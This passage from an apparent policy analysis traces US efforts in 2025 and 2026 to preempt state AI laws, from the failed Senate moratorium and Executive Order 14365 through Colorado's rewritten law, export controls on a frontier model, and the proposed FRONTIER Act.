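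Other opponents objected on principle to Washington overriding the states. Reason lists Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, among them. In the Senate Commerce Committee statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. She also named the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents.

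Both sides agreed that a national law would be better than a moratorium alone, but they disagreed about how soon Congress would pass such a law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told NOTUS that he hoped for federal legislation in "months, not years" (*House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*). Congress's record gave little support for this hope, since it had repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law. A moratorium would also have made a federal law less urgent for AI companies by freeing them from state rules. In 2026, Bullock was still urging Congress to act.

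Concern about frontier safety played a small part in the moratorium's defeat. The governors, parents and musicians who fought it were mostly defending laws on child safety, fraud and artists' rights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act benefited from the moratorium's breadth, which threatened all of these laws at once. A moratorium covering only state laws on frontier models would have angered far fewer people.

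### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, four Republican senators had openly opposed the provision from the beginning. With all 47 Democrats, they had 51 votes, exactly enough to delete it. One of the four was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had long worked on children's online safety and whose state had passed the ELVIS Act. If Cruz won her over and lost nobody else, the vote would tie and the moratorium would survive.

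A deal reached on the last weekend of June cut the moratorium from ten years to five and protected "generally applicable" state laws, including those on online child safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

| Version | Length | States bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May | 10 years | All | Passed the House in the budget bill, 215–214 |
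| Senate committee text, June | 10 years | Those that take broadband money; after the second ruling, only the new $500 million | Deleted by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn amendment, June 30 | 5 years | Those that take some of the new $500 million | Withdrawn before a vote |

The exemption protected a state law only if the law dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." Reason reports that the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, warned that this phrase would produce lawsuits and leave Blackburn's favored laws exposed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, the think tank that later opposed Utah's HB 286, replied that the longer exemption made those laws more likely to survive. Andrews reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also objected that the lawsuits could create a different patchwork of state rules.

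Chilson was probably right that the new text protected more than the old one, but the critics were more accurate about what it left unprotected. The exemption covered general laws that happen to apply to AI. A state law written for AI chatbots that talk to children is not obviously general. Even a general law would have had to pass a test that no court had applied. Blackburn wanted certainty that Tennessee could enforce its law, but the text offered only a legal argument that it could.

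Frontier laws had even less protection. The amendment targeted state requirements on the design, performance, documentation and civil liability of AI models, unless a general law imposed them. SB 53 is not a general law, because it applies specifically to developers of large AI models, requiring them to publish safety documents. If the federal bill had passed with the amendment and California had then accepted the new money, the state could not have enforced SB 53 until July 2030.

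The deal lasted less than a day. Cantwell said the amendment did nothing for children or consumers and called it a shield for AI and social media companies. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, compiled by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, includes objections from a United Church of Christ ministry and the Writers Guild of America East. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, June 30. She said the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," according to a statement quoted in Hendrix (2025), *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it stopped states from acting. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole section.

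### What the 99–1 vote measured

The Senate reached the issue after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, although the Congressional Record dates the debate June 30 because the sitting had continued overnight. Cruz called up the compromise, praised it, and said that Trump had described it as a terrific agreement. He blamed its collapse on opponents including China and Gavin Newsom. Brown and O'Brien (2025) point out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the many Republican governors and state officials who had also opposed it.

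Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out aye or no and nobody records their names. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium. A voice vote would also have deleted it, but without a count.

The count is a poor measure of how many senators opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Before the deal, the known opponents were the 47 Democrats and about four Republicans. The other 48 senators who voted to delete the moratorium were Republicans who had not openly opposed it from the start. One of them, Cruz, had argued for a five-year version only minutes earlier, so he can't have voted to delete it because he objected to the idea.

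By then, Republicans who favored a moratorium had little reason to defend it. Its sponsor had recommended deleting it, and the text still in the bill was the ten-year version, which Cruz had tried to replace because it lacked support. According to StateScoop, the proposal had lost virtually all its support before the vote. Voting to keep it would have offended governors and parents without saving it. Republican leaders were also short of time, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that at 6 a.m. they still lacked the 50 votes they needed for the whole bill.

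The vote on the moratorium was unusual compared with others that night. An amendment on Medicare, offered just before the one on the moratorium, and an amendment on solar and wind power, offered just after it, both failed 47–53, entirely along party lines. If Republicans had still been fighting for the moratorium, the vote on it would probably have looked more like these, with a few Republicans joining the Democrats.

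It is harder to say when the result became certain. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also said that hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive. The compromise might have passed, but probably not easily, because Cruz could lose only three Republicans and three of the original four opponents had made no deal with him. Inside Privacy also lists Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as a sponsor of the amendment to delete the moratorium. If she was not one of the original four, opponents may have had 51 votes even without Blackburn.

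Most of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium joined a result that a few Republicans and a united Democratic party had already decided. The Markup similarly attributes the defeat to a "small rebellion" in a closely divided Senate. Still, almost no Republican thought the moratorium worth a recorded vote in its favor, even though the White House's technology advisers and some of the country's largest companies wanted it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and he opposed the budget bill as a whole, so he was not voting out of loyalty to the package.

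### The second attempt, through the defense bill

After the vote, Guthrie promised to keep working for preemption. In November, House Republican leaders tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy for the coming year. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than six decades, so members often try to attach unrelated measures to it. On November 18, Trump called for a single federal AI standard and urged Congress to pass it in either the defense bill or a separate bill.

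The defense bill avoided the problems that had defeated the moratorium in July. The Byrd Rule does not apply to it. Senior members of both parties settle the final text in private, and the two chambers then usually pass it unamended. If the negotiators had accepted a preemption clause, it could have become law without a separate vote in either chamber, and Blackburn would have had no chance to ask for one.

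The disadvantage was that the defense bill could be filibustered, so Senate leaders needed 60 votes, including at least seven Democrats even if every Republican supported it. Republicans therefore needed Democrats to agree to include a moratorium in December, whereas in June Democrats had needed four Republicans to remove one.

Democrats objected to overriding state laws without strong federal rules in their place. Several Republicans also objected, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Sanders had led the Republican governors against the first moratorium. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who had promoted the idea, said that the defense bill was not the best place for it and that leaders would look for another. The final bill did not override state AI laws. Later that month, Trump signed an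 executive order against those laws, but it could not override them as an act of Congress can.

The negotiators left the clause out and Scalise announced the decision, but no single person clearly blocked it. Both the negotiators and Scalise had to consider whether Democrats would withhold their votes and how many Republicans would complain. How much each concern mattered is unknown, because the clause never came to a vote.

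### Did veto points stop either attempt?

The evidence that a majority of the House wanted the July moratorium is weak. The House approved it only as part of a large budget bill, by one vote, and the Rules Committee prevented a separate vote on it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill in May and then said she had not known the moratorium was in it. The bill would have failed if she had voted no. Andrews reports that she was among the House members threatening to reject the final bill if it kept the AI language. The committee vote against removing the moratorium is better evidence of support, but it covers only one committee.

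The Senate rejected the moratorium, but the ban that the House passed almost certainly would not have become law anyway. It would probably have needed 60 votes to survive a Byrd Rule objection, and Democrats had no reason to supply them. The Byrd Rule therefore weakened the proposal before the full Senate considered it, reducing it from a ban on every state to a condition on a small amount of funding.

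The weaker version had a better chance, and would probably have become law if the Senate had not deleted it. Inside Privacy reports that the Senate passed the budget bill on July 1 by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, that the House passed it on July 3 by 218 to 214, and that Trump signed it the next day. If the moratorium had still been in the bill, one more Republican no vote would have defeated it in the Senate, and two changed votes would have defeated it in the House by producing a tie. Greene might have cast one of those two votes. But Republicans were under great pressure to pass the president's main bill, and threats of this kind often fade before the final vote.

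On balance, the Senate blocked the weaker moratorium, though the case is less clear than Newsom's veto of SB 1047. It was also an ordinary defeat within the Senate, where a majority voted against it. Republicans used reconciliation because of the filibuster, but abolishing the filibuster would probably not have saved the moratorium. Forty-seven Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, so even a Senate that decided everything by simple majority would have rejected it unless the Blackburn deal had held. Without the filibuster or the Byrd Rule, however, the Senate could have considered a ban that didn't threaten broadband grants, which some Republicans might have found easier to support.

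If the negotiators had included preemption in the defense bill, it would very probably have become law, because Congress always passes that bill. But neither chamber ever voted on adding a preemption clause to it, so there is no good evidence that a majority of either wanted one there. The negotiators' inaction could count as a refusal, but it could also mean that House leaders had looked for votes and not found them. The attempt therefore failed without clearly meeting the test for blocking. House leaders were still free to try again with another bill, and they did so in 2026.

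## What a president can do without Congress

On December 11, 2025, nine days after House Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, President Trump acted against state AI laws by signing Executive Order 14365. This was a unilateral executive action, in which a president directs federal agencies without a new law from Congress, so neither a committee nor a filibuster can block it. But agencies can use only the powers they already have, and Congress had given them little power over state AI laws.

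### Why an order cannot displace state law

The Constitution ranks federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not a president's instructions to his own officials. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's judgment in favor of Mexican prisoners. The authorities had not told the prisoners of their right to contact a consulate. The Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the president that power.

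A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only on subjects that Congress has authorized it to regulate. Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order does not itself claim to preempt state law. It directs officials to look for ways existing law might let them challenge or preempt state AI laws, and to make such laws costly for states to keep.

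### What the order told agencies to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, argues that state laws form a patchwork of 50 regimes, push companies to build ideological bias into models, and sometimes regulate conduct beyond a state's borders. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gives agencies the following instructions.

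| Section | Instruction | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9; joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Still missing on June 22 |
| 5(a) | Commerce makes states on the list ineligible for leftover broadband money | March 11 | Still missing on September 30 |
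| 5(b) | All agencies consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None | No sign of withheld money by mid-June |
| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a reporting standard that would preempt state laws | 90 days after the list | Still waiting for the list on June 22 |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception preempts state laws | March 11 | Proposed statement on July 1 |
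| 8 | White House advisers draft a preemption proposal for Congress | None | Framework released in March |

Most of the plan depended on the Commerce Department's list, which was supposed to identify targets for the task force, determine which states lost broadband money and start the countdown to the FCC's deadline. The Washington Legal Foundation reported on June 22 that Commerce had published neither the list nor the broadband notice, and that the delay had left the FCC waiting. The order avoided the veto points in Congress, but one department's inaction stalled it, much as a committee chair can stall a bill.

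Commerce has not given a full public explanation. One possible reason is that a list limited to Democratic states would look partisan, while one that included Utah or Texas would anger Republicans who had passed their own AI laws. With a list, states would also know exactly what to challenge in court.

The order's only exemptions are in Section 8, under which the proposal to Congress must not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety rules are not exempt. Bullock points out that the exemptions apply only to the proposal, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reports that the White House has said it would not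 target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. The order's sections on lawsuits and grants contain no such limit.

An earlier draft of the order was more hostile to frontier AI laws. Bullock reports that a version leaked in November criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion." The signed order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought this change lowered the likelihood that the administration would target SB 53 from virtually certain to probable.

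### Suing the states

The order names two legal theories for the Justice Department's task force to use and permits it to use others. The first is the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for using this doctrine against state AI laws in September 2025. It relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. On this view, a bill such as the RAISE Act would fail because it would burden developers across the country and be unlikely to make New Yorkers much safer.

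Bullock considers the argument weak. The rule in *Pike* would have forced growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, mainly to benefit the state's growers, and the Court expressly distinguished it from safety legislation. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. Bullock reads the majority opinion as generally protecting state laws that don't deliberately favor local businesses. He thinks legislators should judge whether a safety law does enough good to justify its cost.

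A claim that SB 53 favors local companies would be especially weak, because several of the largest developers it regulates are based in California. A law that imposed audits only on out-of-state developers would be much easier to challenge, but no state has passed one.

The second theory is that existing federal regulations already preempt some state AI laws, but few federal regulations deal with AI development. Bullock adds that an affected company could make the same argument in its own lawsuit, and that as of December 2025 he knew of no company that had done so against the most prominent state laws.

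The order also directs Commerce to look for laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. This argument is more relevant to frontier laws, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to publish and report information. Courts usually let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that describing its approach to catastrophic risk is also a statement of opinion on a disputed subject. The state would reply that a safety framework describes what the company itself does, and that an incident report is purely factual. This reply seems stronger for incident reports than for frameworks.

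Even a successful suit would remove only one law, or part of one. The Washington Legal Foundation, which favors federal preemption, concedes that litigation is slow and that the Justice Department has a harder time suing alone than joining a private company's case.

### Withholding broadband money

The order's other main threat concerned the BEAD broadband program, which Ted Cruz had already tried to use against state AI laws in June 2025. Section 5 targets the program's non-deployment funds, the money left over after states pay to build networks. These funds total about $21 billion, roughly half the program's budget.

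Cruz's condition was supposed to apply only to new money, which states could decline. The order threatens money that Congress had already divided among the states. New Hampshire, for example, received $18.6 million for building networks and has nearly $200 million left for other uses, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). A small state with a modest AI law could lose more than ten times what it received for construction.

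Opponents say the administration cannot add this condition, because Congress set the formula for dividing the money and did not authorize officials to withhold it for unrelated reasons. In the order, the administration claims that differing AI laws threaten broadband projects, to connect the two. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since requiring an AI company to publish a safety plan has little effect on anyone's ability to lay cable. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union makes the same objection about grant conditions in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) and calls the whole plan "a hodgepodge" of faulty legal theories.

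A recent case supports the objection. In 2025 the Transportation Department required states that received its grants to help enforce federal immigration law. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled that November that the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated constitutional limits on spending conditions.

But the broadband statute gives states fewer grounds for a challenge. It exempts decisions about the program from the federal law against arbitrary agency action, and it allows courts to overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that this limit doesn't apply when an agency acts outside the statute altogether. Bullock thinks they have a decent chance but that nobody can predict the outcome. Even a state that won could wait years for its money.

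No court has had to decide, because the administration has not named any state. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs the program, said on March 6 that it needed more time to review comments before issuing guidance (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised the guidance within a couple of months, and in June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised it for the summer.

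On September 3, NTIA published a notice about some of the leftover money, but it covered only a new round of construction. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), the agency left other uses to later guidance, which would also have to list the states that were ineligible because of their AI laws. Keith reports that six senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance on September 30.

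The delay has kept every state waiting for this part of its money, including states with no AI laws. It has also left legislators guessing which bills might cost their states their share. Virginia's Democratic legislators, for instance, shelved AI bills without knowing whether Commerce would consider any of them onerous. A published list would have worried legislators in the states it named but reassured those elsewhere.

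Section 5 also covers other grants. Agencies may require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and Bullock estimates agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. He expects they could lawfully withhold only a small part, because Congress wrote a separate statute for each grant and did not have AI laws in mind.

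Like Cruz's condition, the threat of losing money is likely to have the least effect on California and New York, which had already passed frontier AI laws and whose leaders had strong political reasons to resist Trump.

### What the two commissions could preempt

The FCC's task is the part of the order most directly relevant to frontier developers. A federal reporting and disclosure standard could preempt the central duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the standard were also weak, developers would have fewer duties than before.

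Congress gave the FCC authority over telecommunications, and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that it was examining whether its main statute could cover AI. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, concluded that an attempt to use it this way was very unlikely to succeed, and Bullock agrees. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as they once did, and they now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a major new subject.

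The FTC has a firmer basis for regulating AI companies, since it can act against deceptive business practices in most industries. The order asked it to explain when this power preempts state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs." The idea is that a law against discriminatory results might push a developer to make its model give inaccurate answers. The developer would then be deceiving customers who expected accurate ones, so complying with the state law would violate federal law.

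Jung (2026) had warned in February, in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, that this argument gave the agency little power to preempt state laws. Bullock knew of no earlier case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Colorado's original law also prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and it did not require models to produce false statements.

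The FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, almost four months late, and took comments until July 31. The statement is based on the premise that consumers expect an AI system to give the best answer it can. As Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, the FTC would therefore pursue companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones. It would not pursue companies over ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits.

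Under the proposal, a company could not defend itself by saying that a state had required the change, because Congress did not create an exception for conduct that state law requires, as National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* emphasizes. But a company could avoid the problem by prominently telling customers what it has done. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* notes that a line hidden in the terms of service would not be enough.

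Disclosure badly weakens the case for preemption, because a developer that adjusts its model to satisfy Colorado and tells its users can obey both governments. State and federal law would conflict only if a state required the adjustment and forbade the developer to mention it. The same National Law Review article notes that the proposal contains no formal preemption rule, although it suggests that state laws could conflict with federal ones. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) goes further and says the statement makes no meaningful argument for preemption.

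Moriarty also finds that a document meant to reduce regulation would increase it. If the FTC can treat an expectation of accuracy as an implied promise, it can do the same with an expectation that a chatbot will keep personal data secure or won't favor advertisers in its recommendations. Developers could then face federal claims over promises they never stated. He doubts the theory because the FTC itself refused to treat mere silence about a danger as deception in *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spurt hot fuel. The FTC feared that the concept would have no limits.

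Others object to the government judging accuracy at all. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Moriarty thinks the text covers only what companies claim about their models, not what the models output, so a company could openly sell a chatbot with a political slant. This narrower reading would survive a First Amendment challenge more easily, but a company under investigation might change its model rather than test that reading in court.

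Frontier laws would be largely unaffected on either reading, because they don't require a developer to change a model's answers.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring. It also required extensive documentation. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

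On April 9, xAI sued in federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing the law. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side about two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, not that federal law preempted it. The usual form of this argument is that a company liable for unequal results will treat people differently by race or sex to even them out. The department may have chosen it partly for procedural reasons, because a federal civil rights statute lets the attorney general join some private suits about equal protection.

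Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department intervened. The Washington Legal Foundation says the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later and counts the case as the task force's first victory. The order probably put the state's agreement into effect, since a judge is unlikely to have settled a new constitutional question in three days with the state no longer resisting. On May 14, five weeks after xAI sued, Colorado replaced the law.

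The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no sign of carrying out its threat to take a state to court. That is accurate only if joining xAI's suit doesn't count. Intervening was a smaller step than filing a case and took very little effort, but it put the federal government's lawyers and authority behind the company.

Judging by the timing, the pressure seems to have worked well. Colorado put its law on hold within hours of the federal government getting involved and rewrote it within weeks, probably without any judge having found it unconstitutional. The concession was limited, though, because the law was not yet in force. Pausing it spared the state a court fight without ending any protection residents already had.

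Colorado's leaders had also wanted to change the law long before the suit. Governor Jared Polis criticized the law even though he had signed it, and Bullock attributes his support for the 2025 moratorium to a wish to be rid of it. Legislators had already postponed its start. Without xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado would probably still have weakened the law or postponed it again, perhaps later and on different terms. The suit gave the state a deadline and critics a reason to move quickly.

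Colorado diluted its law, in the sense used for SB 53, rather than simply repealing it. Moriarty says the new version makes existing federal and state civil rights laws the standard for judging AI systems in housing, employment, lending and similar decisions. The FTC still criticizes the new version in its proposal because companies can be liable when a customer uses their product in a discriminatory way, so the administration did not get everything it wanted. Colorado's legislature and governor still had to agree to the change, and they decided how far it went.

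The episode is weak evidence about what would happen to a law that a state's leaders want to keep. Newsom would have much more reason to fight for SB 53 than Polis had to fight for Colorado's law.

### Frontier laws without a challenger

The Justice Department's argument against Colorado's law, which concerned discrimination, would not help much against frontier laws. SB 53 does not require developers to even out results between groups. A challenge would have to use the First Amendment or the dormant commerce clause, and nobody appears to have brought one against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

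The most likely explanation is that no developer has had enough reason to sue. SB 53 changed little for the leading companies, and challenging a light transparency law would bring a company bad publicity for little gain. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. Developers will have more reason to sue once they have to pay auditors or New York's new office adds reporting duties. The Justice Department could then join a company's suit, as it did in Colorado.

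The order has not stopped states from legislating. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. While the Illinois bill awaited Pritzker's signature, its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying that Illinois was "pretty independent."

The number of bills is a poor measure of the order's effect, though, because legislators can introduce a bill without expecting it to pass. Roll Call found that the response depended on a state's politics, and that lawmakers close to the administration were more likely to take its threats seriously. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia said in December that the order went too far and that a national framework should come through Congress, but his bill, HB 286, died after the White House opposed it in a letter.

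### Export controls on Fable 5

The administration used its powers very differently in June 2026, when federal export controls removed Anthropic's Fable 5 model from public access. These controls restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They can also affect customers in the United States, because US rules treat some transfers to foreign nationals inside the country as exports, and a company with millions of users may not know which of them are foreign nationals.

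Without a vote in any legislature, federal officials made one company's model unavailable to the public. This restrained a frontier developer more than any state law then in force, because Newsom's veto and Hochul's amendments had kept bans on releasing dangerous models out of those laws.

The administration could restrict a model in June because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch wide authority to control exports for national security reasons. The act also exempts most of those decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. No comparable statute lets the president set aside state AI laws, and the administration's campaign against those laws was still delayed in June because a list due in March had not been issued.

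Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law, however. SB 1047 would have applied one stated test to every covered developer, and a company could have disputed the result in court. With export controls, officials can act against a single product, explain little and reverse themselves at will. That discretion is valuable if a dangerous model requires a quick response. But it also lets an administration favor some companies over others, and developers can't easily plan for a rule they see only when it is applied to them.

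Restraints imposed by executive action also last only as long as a president wants them to. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department tried to make frontier developers report to the government, using its information-gathering power under the Defense Production Act, a law meant for industrial mobilization. Bullock calls the attempt controversial. Trump revoked Biden's AI policy soon after taking office and needed no vote in Congress to do it. The next president could lift export controls on a model, or revoke Order 14365, just as easily.

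### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

Alongside the controls, the administration asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. An order in June provided for reviews that developers could legally decline. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

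Under the accord, the leading developers are supposed to undergo outside audits before Illinois can require them in 2028. But the accord isn't legally binding, so a company that abandons it will suffer only embarrassment, while skipping an audit that Illinois requires will be illegal. The accord also doesn't commit companies that didn't sign it to anything.

Existing laws could still make some of these promises enforceable. If a developer includes the accord's commitment to an external auditor in its SB 53 framework, California's elected attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. The FTC has long treated broken public promises as deceptive, so it could also act against a company that advertised an outside audit and never had one, but the president appoints the commissioners who would make that decision.

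## The federal bills of 2026: a ceiling or a floor for state laws

Neither Trump's executive order nor his accord with developers could displace a state AI law, so a single national rule still required an act of Congress. The main House proposals of 2026 combined preemption with federal duties on frontier developers, whereas the 2025 moratorium had offered states nothing in return for their laws. The range of state laws these proposals would displace shrank during the year. A draft released in June would have displaced any state law aimed at how companies build AI models. A bill introduced in July would have displaced state laws on three subjects, and a revision outlined in November would displace only state laws weaker than the federal rule.

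### From a bare ban to an exchange

On March 20, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump's December order had called for. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats had little reason to support such a light standard, and Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes to end a Senate filibuster. Jung (2026) concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption requires a bipartisan compromise.

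Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him, and Bullock reports that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, persuaded her. On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte accepted binding duties on developers, and Trahan accepted a three-year ban on a broad class of state laws.

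The draft had little support outside the software industry. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the bill's supporters, and Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO among the critics of its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Opposition also came from the right, where Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

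Obernolte and Trahan then separated the rules for frontier developers from the rest of the draft and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision of her own.

| Proposal | Federal duties | State laws displaced | Duration | What states keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 20 | A "minimally burdensome" standard, in outline | Those in conflict with federal AI policy, under the order that commissioned it | Left to a later bill | Under the same order, rules on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI |
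| Great American AI Act draft, June 4 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits, limited whistleblower protection | Those "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | Three years | General laws, common law, rules on use and deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Safety frameworks, faster incident reports, yearly audits, licensed assessments of the largest developers, emergency orders | New duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits, incident reporting | No end date | General laws, rules on deployers and users, protection of minors, state procurement |
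| Trahan's revision, November 19 | The July duties, with wider incident reporting and rules on AI that helps build AI | Those less protective than the federal rule | Depends on bill text not released by November 29 | More protective state laws |

### What developers would owe

The June draft took much of its content from the states. Bullock notes that some of its transparency provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the same deadlines for incident reports, 15 days or 24 hours. The largest addition was a system of federally licensed auditors called independent verification organizations. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to hire one to check whether it followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in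 Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits would have been every six months.

The July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed organization to assess its safety work at least every six months.

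These duties are stricter than SB 53's in several ways. A young company that had earned $120 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would need a federal safety framework, which SB 53 does not require of it because its yearly revenue is below $500 million. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Bullock says that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only superficially, and federal minimums could end that.

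The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding. SB 1047 would have required developers to withhold dangerous models, whereas this bill lets the company decide first and the government may intervene afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that this leaves the first decision to companies with a strong incentive to release.

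The same section would also restrain the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat June's action against Fable 5 citing that risk, officials would have to put their findings in writing, inform Congress within three days and justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. They might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

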